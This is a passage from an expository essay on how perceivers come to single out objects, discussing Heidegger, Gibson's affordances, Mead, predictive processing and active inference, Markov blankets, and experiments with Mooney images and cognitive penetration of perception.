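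Martin Heidegger (1889–1976), Husserl's most famous student, said that we usually encounter things as equipment. Each piece of equipment is for something, and it has that use only because of how it fits with other things. In his example, a hammer is for hammering, hammering is for fastening, and fastening protects a building that shelters someone from bad weather. If there were nothing to fasten, nothing could be a hammer. Susi and Ziemke point out that equipment, for Heidegger, is there for users in general and depends on shared customs. This separates him from Uexküll, since a hammer is still a hammer when the carpenter is hungry.

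Heidegger also differs from the others because, for Heidegger, using a thing smoothly makes it less of an object for the user, in the sense of something he faces and examines. While the hammering goes well, the carpenter attends to the work and isn't aware of the hammer as a thing with properties. The hammer is ready-to-hand. If the head comes loose, the hammer becomes conspicuous (unready-to-hand), and he may end up staring at it as a mere object (present-at-hand). Mead's view is closer to this than it looks, since he thought that an object appears only when a person holds back some of her responses. Both men suggest that people confront a thing as an object only when their activity is interrupted.

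### When the mouse stops working

In *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand*, Dotov, Nie and Chemero (2010) set out to test Heidegger's description in the laboratory. Participants played a simple video game in which they steered an object on the screen with a mouse. During each trial of about a minute, the experimenters briefly disrupted the link between the mouse and the object, then restored it.

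In the first experiment, the researchers analysed the small fluctuations in the players' movements. Any such signal mixes slow and fast fluctuations, and in some signals the power at frequency *f* is proportional to 1/*f*^β, where a larger β means the slow fluctuations dominate more. If β is 0, the signal is white noise and each fluctuation is independent of those before it, but if β is near 1, a fluctuation is related to others much earlier in the trial. The players' movements showed these long-range correlations while the mouse worked, and the correlations weakened when it didn't.

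Dotov and colleagues take the correlations as a sign that the parts of a system are continually adjusting to each other, and infer that the player and a working mouse form one extended system. In the second experiment, participants did a separate mental task while they played. They did worse at it during the disruption, apparently because the mouse or the game now took up some of their attention.

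Later work by members of the same group has supported these results. In *Cognitive and movement measures reflect the transition to presence-at-hand*, Dotov, Nie and colleagues (2017) report two experiments, the second replicating the first. A different analysis of the movements again indicated that the tool was less well integrated with its user during the disruption. Physiological measures showed that the change doesn't necessarily involve a stress response, so it is probably not just annoyance. Dotov and Chemero (2014), in *Breaking the perception-action cycle*, also found that people took a more cognitive attitude to the task when the tool stopped making sense to them.

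Almost anyone would expect the finding about attention, whether or not they agree with Heidegger, because people attend to things that go wrong. The finding about movement is more distinctive, but it has other possible explanations. A player whose mouse has stopped working presumably makes abrupt corrections, and these could weaken the correlations even if hand and mouse had never formed a single system. It is also unclear what the experiments show about *objects*, because no one measured whether the players took the mouse to be one thing before or during the disruption, and the players may have been attending to the screen all along. At most, the disruption changed how much they attended to the mouse, and they may have been able to tell it from the mouse pad throughout.

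### The quarrel over the postbox

The Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka wrote in 1935 that a postbox invites people to post letters. He called this felt pull its demand character and thought it came from the observer's need. The postbox on the corner attracts Mira only when she has a letter in her bag, although the metal box is the same either way. So Koffka located the demand character in the postbox as she experiences it, which he distinguished from the physical postbox.

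The American psychologist James J. Gibson thought there was no need for a second postbox. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his last book (1979), he replaced the demand character with what he called an affordance. The affordances of an animal's surroundings are what they offer the animal, for good or ill. A surface affords sitting if it is horizontal, flat, extended and rigid, and about as high as the sitter's knees. A person can grasp a five-inch cube in one hand but not a ten-inch cube, because the larger cube is wider than the span of the hand.

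An affordance depends on the animal's body and abilities, but not on what it currently wants. According to Gibson, the real postbox is the only one there is, and it affords letter-posting to anyone who writes letters in a community with a postal system. Mira may feel a special attraction to it when she has a letter to send, but that attraction is different from the affordance, which was there before she had the letter.

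This makes affordances relative to animals without making them subjective. A stool that is knee-high for Mira is chest-high for her two-year-old, so it affords sitting to her and not to him. Anyone could establish this with a tape measure. It is true whether or not either of them wants to sit, and both of them could be wrong about it. Gibson describes the visual cliff, an experiment in which a strong sheet of glass extends over a drop. Many babies patted the glass and then refused to crawl onto it. The glass afforded them support that they failed to perceive, which would be impossible if perceivers conferred affordances on things.

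Psychologists who follow Gibson disagree about whether an affordance is a disposition of the object, as fragility is, or a relation between object and animal. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that neither side takes affordances to be mental. It also describes a distinction between affordances and invitations that partly settles the disagreement. A person in an ordinary room could do thousands of things, such as crawl under her chair or throw her phone across the room. Invitations are the few possibilities that matter to her at the moment and that she notices. Koffka was right about invitations, since Mira's needs affect which of a thing's affordances she notices, but her body and surroundings determine which affordances exist. Whether her needs also affect how she divides the scene into things is a separate question, which psychologists have tested by changing what people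 plan to do.

Gibson maintained that light reaching the eye carries the information about what things afford. His account works better for surfaces that people sit on or climb than for the postbox, an example he defended. Suppose the post office stops collecting from the box on Mira's corner. The box reflects the same light as before but no longer affords posting letters, so Mira can't tell from the light whether the post office still empties it. Gibson's remark that everyone over the age of six knows what a postbox is for suggests that she relies on what she knows. Being a postbox, like being a screwdriver, is observer-relative in Searle's sense.

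### How high a step can you climb?

*Perceiving affordances* (Warren, 1984) reports the first published experiments designed to study affordances. In three experiments, Warren varied the height of a stair's riser, the vertical part of a step, relative to people's leg length. He used a biomechanical model of climbing to predict the height at which people would stop judging steps climbable. He used measurements of the energy people use on stairs of different heights to predict which steps they would say they preferred.

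Both predictions held. People stopped judging a step climbable when it was higher than about 88 percent of their leg length, which Warren calculated by subtracting sitting height from standing height. The University of Oklahoma Health Sciences Center's *Climbability* gives the same figure. Someone with 80-centimetre legs, whose limit is about 70 centimetres, should therefore reject a 75-centimetre step that someone with 90-centimetre legs, whose limit is about 79, should accept. People preferred much lower steps, roughly a quarter of their leg length.

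So the same step can look climbable to one person and not to another, and both can be right. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that people soon adjust such judgments when their abilities change, and that even young children can judge what other people are able to do. However, when tall and short boys and men judged projected images of steps in a later experiment, their judgments did not differ with their height.

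Warren's results favour Gibson over Koffka, though not decisively. The participants' judgments followed their leg length even though none of them needed to get upstairs. But Warren had asked them about climbing, so climbing mattered to them for the moment.

These results give less support to the idea that possible actions *individuate* things. Everyone in the experiments saw a step and then judged whether they could climb it. Tall and short people differed over what they could do with the step, but there is no sign that they differed over where it began and ended. The length of someone's legs is also not an expectation. If a tall woman came to believe that she was short, she might judge the step unclimbable, but she could still climb it.

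Gibson's own examples raise a similar difficulty. A stone, he says, can be a missile, a paperweight, a bookend, a hammer or the bob of a pendulum. One stone has all five affordances, so having one of these uses can't be what makes it a single object. Gibson relies instead on a distinction between detached objects, such as stones, and attached ones, which nobody can move without breaking something. The stone's boundary comes from the way it holds together.

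A defender of the view that use individuates objects could reply that moving a stone is also something people do with it. When Mira picks up the stone, all of it comes with her hand and the ground stays where it was. Perhaps the possibility of moving it is enough to mark out the stone as a thing for her, and she then learns what sort of thing it is from its uses as a paperweight or a missile. This seems the most plausible form of the view, and it explains why the kettle is a thing for her and the smell of gas is not. But it gives expectations only a small role, because the stone would come away in one piece even if Mira expected it to crumble.

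### Mountains and stars

People also see objects that nobody could pick up. Mira sees a mountain on the horizon as one thing, and she sees a star the same way, though she will never handle either. If an object is something we expect to be able to touch, it is puzzling that she sees these as objects.

Mead says in *The Relativity of Objects* that we can see distant things with the dimensions they would have if we brought them close enough to both see and handle. In *Stages in the Act*, he says that to think of the matter of a distant planet is to think of how it would feel if we could touch it. He extended this account to electrons. According to *Ontological Assumptions*, a physicist who thinks about particles too small to perceive still thinks of them as having both a place at a distance and something like a contact value. Their resistance to anything else occupying the same space is what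 matters.

This is partly convincing for the mountain. Mira could walk there and put her hand on the rock, and she does see the mountain as something solid that would stop her if she kept going. But she couldn't find where the mountain ends by touching it, because the slope at its foot gets gradually gentler and she would feel no edge. From a distance, she can see the skyline sharply against the sky. What unity the mountain has comes from how it looks.

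Mead himself describes someone who sets off for a mountain expecting a twenty-minute walk, when the mountain is ten miles away. The walk shows that he misjudged the distance, but it gives him no reason to doubt that he saw one mountain.

Stars are harder for Mead to explain. A star looks like a point of light, and nobody sees it with the dimensions it would have within reach. Most people who have looked at the night sky had no idea what a star would be like close up, and those who took the stars for lamps or holes in the sky could count them just as well. What we see as one object can also be two close up. Alpha Centauri looks like a single star to the naked eye, but a telescope shows two. If Mira saw it as it would be close up, she would see two stars without a telescope.

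Mead could say that the contact she anticipates is what counts, and that she anticipates touching one thing. But she anticipates one thing because she sees one point of light, so the anticipation depends on what it was supposed to explain, which is how she comes to see one thing.

He might do better to appeal to action in general instead of contact. Mead says in *Stages in the Act* that looking is itself an activity, in which people move and focus their eyes. Mira can certainly look at a star in this way, and she can also point to it or steer a boat by it. That would rescue the claim that nothing is an object in experience unless someone directs action towards it. But if moving one's eyes is enough, the claim amounts to little more than that people have to look at things to see them, and Mead's account of solidity, grip and resistance no longer helps explain why the star is one thing for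 her. If he requires more than looking, such as steering by the pole star, then a sailor must already have found the star in the sky before she can steer by it.

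## How could a mind work out its objects from predictions?

Mead could not explain how a sailor finds a single star before she steers by it, and Husserl's method could not settle whether people have anticipations that their knowledge doesn't affect. Predictive processing, a theory of the brain, bears on both problems. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive from the senses and uses its mistakes to improve its guesses about what causes those signals. These predictions are expectations in our third sense of the word, the outputs of an unconscious process.

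The idea goes back at least to Hermann von Helmholtz, a nineteenth-century German physicist and physiologist, who held that perception involves unconsciously inferring the most probable cause of a stimulus. In *Qualia as query act, the phenomenology of predictive error coding*, Harris (2025) traces the idea through signal processing, where engineers cut redundancy by predicting each part of a signal from earlier parts, to a layered model of the visual cortex. The British neuroscientist Karl Friston then extended it to a wide range of mental processes, including action.

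### Inferring a barn

Mira is back on the road in front of the red barn. The light reaching her eyes is an observation, *o*. Whatever is standing in the field is a hidden state, *s*, hidden in the sense that her brain has only its effects to go on. A generative model predicts observations from their hidden causes, and it also works backwards, from observations to causes. It does this by giving every combination of the two a probability, p(o, s), which is the probability of the state multiplied by the probability of the observation given that state. Working backwards requires Bayes' rule:

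p(s | o) = p(o | s) p(s) / p(o)

Here p(o) is the total probability of the observation, summed over all the states that could have produced it.

Suppose one in ten of the red barn fronts along this road is a façade. A barn and a façade look the same from the road, so p(o | s) is the same for both, and the probability of a barn stays at 0.9 however long Mira looks. At the corner she glimpses struts with sky behind them. Say the chance of this view is 0.01 for a barn and 0.8 for a façade. Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives 0.009 and 0.08, so the probability of a façade is now 0.08/0.089, or about 0.9.

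Laasik argued that a glimpse like this undermines the earlier views, whereas ordinary counter-evidence would only outweigh them. In the Bayesian model, the views from the road never favoured a barn over a façade, so there is nothing to outweigh. All of Mira's confidence came from what she already believed about barns. Ordinary evidence can therefore produce the kind of abrupt change he describes.

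The model also covers what happens when Mira moves, using transition probabilities, p(next s | s, action). For this, *s* has to include where she is standing as well as what is in the field. Walking left changes her position but not the barn. The barn stays the same in the model, which uses it to predict a different view from each place she could walk to. More generally, on this theory a perceived object is a hidden cause that a mind infers because that cause predicts what the perceiver would sense under different actions.

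This helps with the case of the star. By assuming a single distant source, Mira can predict where the light will fall on her eye whichever way she looks, and she can infer that source without any idea of what a star is like close up. Assuming one source also lets her predict how Alpha Centauri looks to the naked eye, but not how it looks through a telescope, which shows two stars.

With two possibilities the sums are easy. A real scene allows far too many, so in practice the brain would have to improve an approximate guess, Q(s). A quantity called variational free energy measures how badly the guess fits:

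F = Σ Q(s) ln [Q(s) / p(o, s)]

F can never be lower than −ln p(o), which measures how surprising the observation is under the model, and it reaches that minimum only when the guess matches the answer from Bayes' rule. If Mira sees the struts but keeps her probability of 0.9 for a barn, F is about 4.17. If she switches to 0.9 for a façade, F falls to 2.42, the lowest value she can reach by changing her guess about the object.

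Friston's theory of active inference also covers how an agent chooses its actions. *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference* (Albarracin, Pitliya and colleagues, 2024) sets out a model in which an agent prefers actions that lead to observations it wants and actions it expects to learn from. Mira can't find out whether she is looking at a barn or a façade by staring at its front for longer. But she expects a different view from the corner depending on which it is, so curiosity alone would be enough to make her walk there.

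### Husserl's terms in the model

All of this sounds much like Husserl. In *Mapping Husserlian phenomenology onto active inference*, Albarracin, Pitliya and colleagues (2022) match his terms with parts of such a model. They call the table of probabilities p(o | s) **A** and the table of transitions **B**.

| Husserl's term | Part of the model |
|---|---|
| Hyletic data (what the senses supply, which limits what we can experience) | Observations, *o* |
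| Perceptual experience | The hidden states, *s*, that the agent is currently inferring |
| Sedimented knowledge (what past experience has left behind) | The tables **A** and **B**, among others |
| Retention and protention | Several candidates, including the prediction signal and the table **B** |
| Fulfilment and disappointment | Low and high free energy |
| Horizon | The sequences of observations that would produce little free energy |

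In their example, someone is surprised to find spray paint on the back of an oak tree, revises her model, and expects the paint on her next visit. One advantage of the mapping is that surprise comes in degrees. The façade, which did not fit neatly into Smith and McIntyre's three grades, has some probability in the model, and a friend's warning raises that probability.

The mapping leaves a lot open, as Albarracin and colleagues partly acknowledge by calling it a first sketch. They offer no simulation or experiment, and they take no position on whether anything in the brain corresponds to the model or whether it is only a useful way to describe experience. They also offer more than one counterpart for protention, and their two papers treat hyletic data differently. In the 2022 paper, sensory data limit what we experience in the present moment but are not part of it, whereas in the 2024 paper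 they identify the impression of the present moment with raw sensory data. If a framework can accommodate both readings, its fit with Husserl is weak evidence for either.

Nothing in the table corresponds to Husserl's X, the sense of one particular thing. The two drivers in front of matching barns could infer the same state from the same model, so the mapping is not evidence for or against the reference claim.

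The most serious gap concerns where the hidden states come from. To simulate an agent, a researcher supplies its states and tables or has it learn them from data. If the researcher writes in "barn" as one of the possible states, the simulation can show how an agent recognises a barn but not how barns became objects for it in the first place. Ramstead, Seth and colleagues (2022), in *From Generative Models to Generative Passages*, propose that we model what Husserl called the constitution of objects as inference. That proposal answers the circularity worry only if the agent can also discover which causes to infer. (Husserl would probably have objected on other grounds. As Ramstead and colleagues say themselves, he thought that the sciences presuppose standards of truth and evidence, and so can't be the source of them.)

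### Does the cortex signal its mistakes?

Predictive coding is a more specific proposal about how a brain could carry out this kind of inference. Higher areas of the cortex send predictions down to lower areas, which send back the part of their input that differs from the predictions. If this is right, neurons that signal errors should respond more strongly to an unexpected stimulus than to an expected one.

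Harris lists several findings that fit this account. The brain's response to a stimulus shrinks when the stimulus repeats (repetition suppression). A different tone in a run of identical tones produces an extra electrical response in the brain (mismatch negativity). People also feel a sensation less strongly when their own movement causes it, as they would if the brain discounted whatever it had predicted.

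Fatigue could also explain the first two findings. Neurons that respond to a tone may respond less each time it repeats, regardless of what the listener expects, while a different tone excites neurons that haven't fired recently. To distinguish fatigue from prediction, an experimenter has to make the repetition unexpected. She can repeatedly play four identical tones followed by a different one until the listener expects the change, and then play five identical tones. The response to the fifth tone should be small if fatigue explains the earlier findings, and large if the cortex signals prediction errors.

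The location of the large response also matters. In predictive coding, error signals arise at every level, including the first areas of the cortex to receive sensory input. If only areas far from the senses responded to the broken pattern, the brain would be detecting a violated expectation, but not in the way predictive coding requires.

A positive result would still not amount to a theory of objects, because a brain could register that a tone has the wrong pitch without representing anything that makes the tones. *The phantastic organ*, a 2026 review of the field, warns that predictive coding means different things in different disciplines, from the way synapses organise themselves to structure learning. Structure learning, which includes finding out what causes there are to infer, matters most here, and experiments with odd tones don't test it.

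### Five states or twenty-five?

The causes an agent infers could depend on what it can do. In a small example, a cup stands on a saucer at one of five places on a shelf. One agent, the pusher, can only push the saucer one place left or right, and the cup moves with it. Another agent, the lifter, can also pick up the cup and set it down one place left or right.

The pusher needs only one number, the pair's place on the shelf, from 1 to 5. A push to the right adds one, except at the end of the shelf, where nothing happens. The pusher could keep separate numbers for the cup and the saucer, but they would always be equal. The second number would therefore never improve a prediction, so the pusher's simplest model has five states and one object.

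For the lifter, the cup and the saucer can each be at any of five places, which makes 25 states. The lifter has reason to count two objects, rather than one with 25 possible positions, because lifting changes the cup's place and leaves the saucer's alone. A single table for lifting the cup to the right, listing the probability of getting from each state to each of the 25, would have 25 × 25 = 625 entries. A separate table for each object needs only 5 × 5 = 25 entries, or 50 in all. Pushing the saucer requires longer tables. The cup may ride along on it, and suppose that the saucer stops if it bumps into the cup standing on the bare shelf. Each object's next place then depends on where both are, but two tables still need only 250 entries in all, instead of 625.

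If the pair is at place 3 and is pushed to the right, the pusher's model predicts 4. The lifter's model predicts that the cup will be at 4 and the saucer at 4, which is the same event. The two models match for every push that starts with the cup on the saucer. The pusher's model doesn't cover lifting, so it makes no false predictions about it. The pusher could even learn from the lifter that cups come off saucers and still track only one number, because the difference never matters to anything the pusher does. Both agents can therefore agree about what every action would do and still group the things on the shelf differently.

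This supports the selection claim, although the agents' expectations differ here only because their abilities do. Expectations can also change which objects an agent tracks when abilities are the same. Suppose someone has glued the cup to the saucer without telling the lifter. The lifter will keep tracking two objects and 25 states, 20 of which can't occur. Another agent with the same abilities who knows about the glue will need only five states. These two agents, though, do disagree about a fact, and trying to lift the cup will show which of them is right.

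The pusher can't group things however it likes either. If the lifter moves the cup to place 5 while the saucer is at place 2, none of the pusher's five states fits what it then observes. The one-object model worked because nobody had taken the cup off the saucer.

### Objects as what interaction settles on

Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist, helped found cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves through feedback. He reached a related idea through mathematics and drew a bolder conclusion. A creature's movements change its sensations, and its sensations change its movements. In *Objects*, an essay first presented in 1976, von Foerster (2003) combined these two effects into one operation that turns each observation into the next, and asked what happens if the creature repeats it endlessly.

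Von Foerster's simplest example is the rule "divide by two and add one", which turns *x* into x/2 + 1. Starting from 4, it gives 3, then 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125. Starting from 1, it gives 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. Both sequences approach 2, which the rule leaves unchanged. Every other starting number also leads to 2, because each step halves the distance to it, as (x/2 + 1) − 2 = (x − 2)/2 shows. Von Foerster called 2 an eigenvalue of the rule (a mathematician would also call it a fixed point), and he proposed that what we call objects are "tokens for stable behaviors" of this kind.

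For example, *x* could be the gap, in centimetres, between Mira's finger and thumb as she reaches for a cup handle 2 centimetres thick. If she corrects half of her error at each moment, her next gap is x + (2 − x)/2, which is von Foerster's rule. Her grip settles at 2 centimetres whether her fingers start too wide or too narrow.

Von Foerster inferred that objects seem to "reside exclusively in the subject's own experience" of these coordinations. Mira's example suggests otherwise, because where her grip settles depends on the thickness of the handle. Her habit of halving her error determines how quickly it settles. If the handle were 3 centimetres thick, the same habit would give x/2 + 1.5, and her grip would settle at 3 centimetres.

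He saw that this raised a problem about objectivity, and his solution was to count an object as objective when one person supposes that there is another like her, who supposes the same in turn, and both treat the object as part of a shared space. But if Mira and her brother both end up with a gap of 2 centimetres, the obvious explanation is the thickness of the handle, which doesn't depend on what either of them supposes about the other.

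Settling on a stable value also isn't enough to make something a single object. Mira adjusts a shower tap until the temperature settles at a comfortable level, but nobody would call that temperature an object. Other rules never settle on one value, such as another of von Foerster's examples, which ends up alternating between about 2.45 and 0.46. This is a little like the figure that sometimes looks like a man and sometimes like a mannequin.

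Fields, Hoffman and colleagues, in *Eigenforms, Interfaces and Holographic Encoding*, connect von Foerster's fixed points with active inference. They go further than he did, describing a world in which neither objects nor spacetime is independent of observers. They stress that a theorist can move the boundary between two interacting systems without changing how the whole behaves, a principle that Fields (2016) also builds on in *Building the Observer into the System*. On the shelf, for example, a push has the same effect whether we draw a line around the cup or around the cup and saucer together. But some lines are better than others, because neither the pusher nor the lifter would have any use for a line around the left half of the cup and the right half of the saucer.

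### Statistical boundaries

Some researchers have hoped to pick out the better lines with a concept from statistics. Suppose a sealed flask of hot coffee is standing in a cold kitchen. The coffee and the air affect each other only through the wall of the flask. If Mira knew the complete history of the wall's temperature, a thermometer in the room would tell her nothing more about the coffee. The wall is then a Markov blanket. Writing *i* for what is inside, *e* for what is outside and *b* for the blanket, the condition is:

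p(i, e | b) = p(i | b) p(e | b)

The American computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" for the variables someone needs to know to infer certain others. Friston and his colleagues used it to define a thing. On their view, anything that lasts has a blanket between itself and its surroundings. In an animal, the senses are the part of the blanket that affects the inside, and the muscles might be the part that affects the outside.

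The philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues objected to this step in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). Pearl's blanket is a feature of a model, so someone who modelled the same kitchen with different variables could find a different blanket. Friston's blanket has to be a real boundary in the world, such as a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the mathematics of Pearl's blanket doesn't establish a boundary of Friston's kind without further assumptions about the world.

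Beck and Ramstead (2025), writing within Friston's tradition, concede much of this in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*. They say that every snapshot of every microscopic element has a blanket, and so does any stretch of a fuse, burning or not. Having a blanket therefore can't be what makes something an object. Requiring a blanket to stay attached to the same matter would exclude some of these cases, but it would also exclude flames, which burn new fuel from one moment to the next. Beck and Ramstead instead add a principle of simplicity, which favors the blankets that give the most compact description of how the whole system behaves.

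Their method starts with measurements of many small elements over time. The algorithm summarises these with a few variables for an object, its boundary and its environment, and labels each element at each moment as part of one of the three. The object and the environment can influence each other only through the boundary, and an element must become part of the boundary before it can pass from one to the other. The algorithm alternates between improving the labels and improving the summary. The researchers run it at least ten times and keep the result with the best score, which measures both accuracy and simplicity.

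One test used a simulation of Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a steel ball swings into a row of others and knocks out the ball at the far end. An older method, which assumes that blankets don't move, found one object centred on the middle ball, whatever the balls were doing. The new method most often labelled whichever ball was swinging as the object and the balls at rest as the environment. Its second most common labelling treated the resting balls as a boundary between a ball on the left and a ball on the right. Beck and Ramstead point out that people also see the toy in two ways, as a pendulum or as two interacting sets of balls.

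So the same principle allows more than one good grouping of the same steel balls, which fits the selection claim. But the groupings are an odd account of *things*. In the more common grouping, the "object" is one ball on the left and a different ball on the right, so it is more like a wave than a piece of steel. In a simulated cell, the method found five objects, including a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus, which most people would call earlier and later stages of the same nucleus. The method seems better at finding distinct patterns of behaviour than at following one thing through its changes.

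The method also needs no perceiver with hopes or plans. A method that looks for the simplest description should presumably find one object in a record of a shelf where the cup never leaves the saucer, and two in a record where the cup is often lifted off. On this picture, an agent's purposes matter because they affect which events it brings about and so has to predict. Beck and Ramstead claim only that good labels help with prediction and compression, not that the labelled objects have metaphysical significance. Their method therefore neither supports nor refutes the existence claim.

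### Is the mind shut inside its model?

According to predictive coding, we perceive by inferring hidden causes. Zahavi (2018), in *Brain, mind, world*, observes that a number of neuroscientists and philosophers conclude from this that what we experience is a simulation generated by the brain. He finds much the same view among nineteenth-century German neo-Kantians, some of whom came to doubt that it was consistent. The theory starts with a brain that receives signals from the world. But the brains that neuroscientists examine are among the things they experience, so if everything we experience is a simulation, those brains are part of it, and the theory undermines its own evidence.

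Some researchers do hold the position Zahavi attacks. The neuroscientist Anil Seth calls perception "controlled hallucination". A 2026 review of his book, *“Being You. A New Science of Consciousness” by Anil Seth*, reports that he compares the causes of our perceptions to Kant's things in themselves, hidden behind a "sensory veil". *The phantastic organ* describes the brain's model as generating an internal reality.

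Piekarski (2017) replied to *Brain, Mind, World* when Zahavi's article was online but not yet in print. He argues that the objection applies to only a few authors, above all the philosopher Jakob Hohwy. Others, such as Andy Clark, think the brain uses predictions to engage with the world, not to depict it, and some versions of the theory use no representations at all. Piekarski adds that several authors trace the approach to Gibson, who believed that we perceive our surroundings directly.

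This shows that someone can accept predictive processing without the veil, but it doesn't show where those who believe in the veil go wrong. Their mistake is to confuse the content of an experience with its object. Mira's guess that there is a barn in the field is part of the content of her experience, because it is how the thing seems to her. That doesn't make the guess what she sees, just as a forecaster who relies on a computer model is forecasting the weather and not the model. If the object of her experience were something her brain had made up, she could have discovered only a change in her brain at the corner. Instead, she discovered that the boards in the field had no building behind them.

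According to the review, Seth argues for the veil on the grounds that our senses pick up only part of the physical world, that we perceive what is useful to us, and that generative models determine the range of our perceptions. All of this could be true of someone who sees the barn itself. She sees it from one side, in the colours her eyes can register, and under a description that her past has made available.

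## Do goals and expectations change which objects people see?

The pusher and the lifter grouped a cup and saucer differently because they could do different things with them. Experiments can show whether people do anything similar, but their results are easy to misread. Suppose Mira goes to meet her brother at the station and later says she saw him at the far end of the platform, but the man there was a stranger. Her expectation may have changed how the stranger looked to her. It may instead have affected whom she paid attention to, how she remembered the man's face, or what she was willing to say about a distant blur. Only a change in how he looked would directly support the content claim.

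### Blotches that turn into a dog

A Mooney image is a photograph with every pixel turned black or white. In a Mooney image of a dog, the dark legs may merge with the shadow and the pale back with the sunlit ground, so most people see only blotches. After seeing the original photograph, they see the dog in the same blotches. According to *Neural dynamics of visual ambiguity resolution by perceptual prior*, this effect can last for days, months or even a lifetime. The images are named after Craig Mooney, who published a set of 40 faces in 1957. Schwiedrzik, Melloni and Schurger (2018) created a new set of more than 500 in *Mooney face stimuli for visual perception research*.

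*Content-specific activity in frontoparietal and default-mode networks during prior-guided visual perception* describes a typical experiment. Nineteen people saw 33 Mooney images, each six times before seeing the original photograph and six times after. They pressed a button to say whether they could recognise and name the object, and at the end of each run they named it aloud as a check. But a viewer could pass both tests by remembering which photograph the image came from.

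A better test of the selection claim is whether people can tell where the object ends. In *Anomalous Perceptions and Beliefs Are Associated With Shifts Toward Different Types of Prior Knowledge in Perceptual Inference*, a dot appeared on a Mooney image of a person or an animal, and viewers had to say whether it lay on the figure. Someone who sees only blotches has no figure to compare the dot with. In an adaptation of this task, people made fewer errors once they had seen the original photographs. But someone who remembered the photograph well might work out the answer without seeing the figure in the blotches.

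Teufel, Dakin and Fletcher (2018), in *Prior object-knowledge sharpens properties of early visual feature-detectors*, avoided this problem. They put small grey patches where the photograph had a contour that the two-tone version had lost. Observers saw two patches, one after the other, and had to say which one contained a very faint edge. They did not need to recognise the picture, and remembering the photograph would not reveal the answer.

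After twelve observers had seen the photographs, the contrast they needed to detect an edge along the missing contour fell by an average of 21 percent. It didn't fall for edges at right angles to the contour, so practice can't explain the improvement. In a second experiment, with 13 new observers, the smallest difference in tilt that they could reliably detect shrank by 26 percent, again only for edges along the contour. A marker showed them in advance where the patch would be and which way the edge might run, so knowing where to look doesn't explain the results either. The experiments are good evidence of a change in what people *see*, but the samples were small, and in the second experiment the difference between the two kinds of edge only just reached statistical significance.

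Together with the dot task, these findings support both the selection claim and the content claim. The viewer starts to treat parts of several blotches as one thing, and she sees that thing as a dog. Knowledge presumably matters less in a well-lit kitchen, where what she sees is less ambiguous. *A psychophysical evaluation of techniques for Mooney image generation* (2024) points out that researchers made the images by hand in almost all earlier studies, and that an ideal image was one that looked meaningless at first. *MooneyMaker* (2026), which describes software that automates the process, reports that techniques designed to make images more ambiguous also lead to a larger gain from seeing the original. Knowledge isn't always enough, either. Young children benefit from it much less than adults do, as *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* indicates.

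Someone who recognises the dog years later didn't know she was about to see the picture, so her knowledge is also not much like a forecast. It fits Sowa's standing knowledge better than Husserl's anticipations, at least as a description of what she brings to the picture. Learning about the picture changes how it looks to her, whereas measuring the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion doesn't make them look equal. This may be because the blotches are compatible with many arrangements of things, while the arrowheads push everyone's visual system in the same direction.

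### Is it only judgement?

Psychologists have reported that chocolate looks closer than feces, that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks, and that thinking about unethical actions makes a room look darker. Firestone and Scholl (2016), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, count more than 175 papers since 1995 that report such effects. They argue that none of these papers gives compelling evidence that beliefs, desires or intentions change what people see. They attribute the results to six pitfalls, such as mistaking a judgement for a perception, letting participants guess what result the experimenter wants, and overlooking the effects of attention or memory.

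One of the oldest examples seems to be an effect on memory rather than perception. In 1947 Jerome Bruner and Cecile Goodman reported that children saw coins as larger than cardboard discs of the same size, and that poor children saw them as larger than rich children did. Later researchers could reproduce the effect only when people judged the coins from memory.

Firestone and Scholl borrow an argument from art history. An eye defect can't explain the stretched figures in El Greco's paintings, though people once thought it did. If a defect had made the world look stretched to him, his canvas would have looked stretched too, and the two distortions would have cancelled out. The same reasoning applies to an experiment in which people who had thought about a misdeed rated the room as darker. Firestone and Scholl repeated it with patches of grey in place of the numerical rating scale. If thinking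 about a misdeed made everything look darker, the patches would look darker too, and people should choose the same patch as anyone else. People who had thought about a misdeed still chose a darker patch, so the misdeed must have affected something other than how the room looked.

They obtained a similar result for a study in which holding a wide rod supposedly made a gap between two poles look narrower. People gave narrower estimates even when they made them using a second gap of the same kind, and later experiments traced the effect to what the task seemed to demand of them. So the effect was on what people *reported*. In Warren's stair experiments, by contrast, people judged only whether they could climb a step, so explaining the results didn't require assuming that the step looked taller.

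The El Greco argument works only when the same distortion should affect both the thing and the scale people use to measure it. It therefore doesn't apply to Mooney images, in which nothing looks uniformly bigger or darker. Firestone and Scholl's thesis is also narrower than their title suggests. They accept that vision makes "unconscious inferences" about light and depth, which they regard as built into the visual system. They deny that Mira's conscious forecasts and wishes shape how a cup looks, but even if that is true, the predictions of an unconscious process could still do so.

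Firestone and Scholl discuss a case close to Mooney images. When a border could belong to the shape on either side, people tend to see the more familiar shape, such as the profile of a woman in a skirt, as the figure and the other side as background. This tendency disappears when the picture is upside down, even for people who know what the upside-down shape is. They conclude that past experience has made the visual system more sensitive to certain contours, and that what people know plays no part.

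The same could be true of Teufel's observers. Looking at the photographs may have tuned their vision directly. This fits the finding that viewers often fail to see upside-down Mooney faces as faces. It also fits work that NYU Langone Health announced in February 2026, in which researchers found that the brain draws on stored images in the high-level visual cortex, which is still part of the visual system, when someone recognises a blurry object after a single exposure.

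The strongest reply comes from experiments that cue people with words instead of photographs. *Effects of meaningfulness on perception* reports that recognition of a desk in one Mooney image rose 16-fold when people heard that the image contained a piece of furniture. The word "furniture" doesn't show the outline of a desk. Such cues also helped people tell whether two images were physically identical. Knowing what an image depicts doesn't reveal the answer to that task, so this improvement is harder to explain as a good guess from a short list, which could explain better recognition. With such cues, there was also a larger early electrical response in the visual system, which peaks about a tenth of a second after an image appears.

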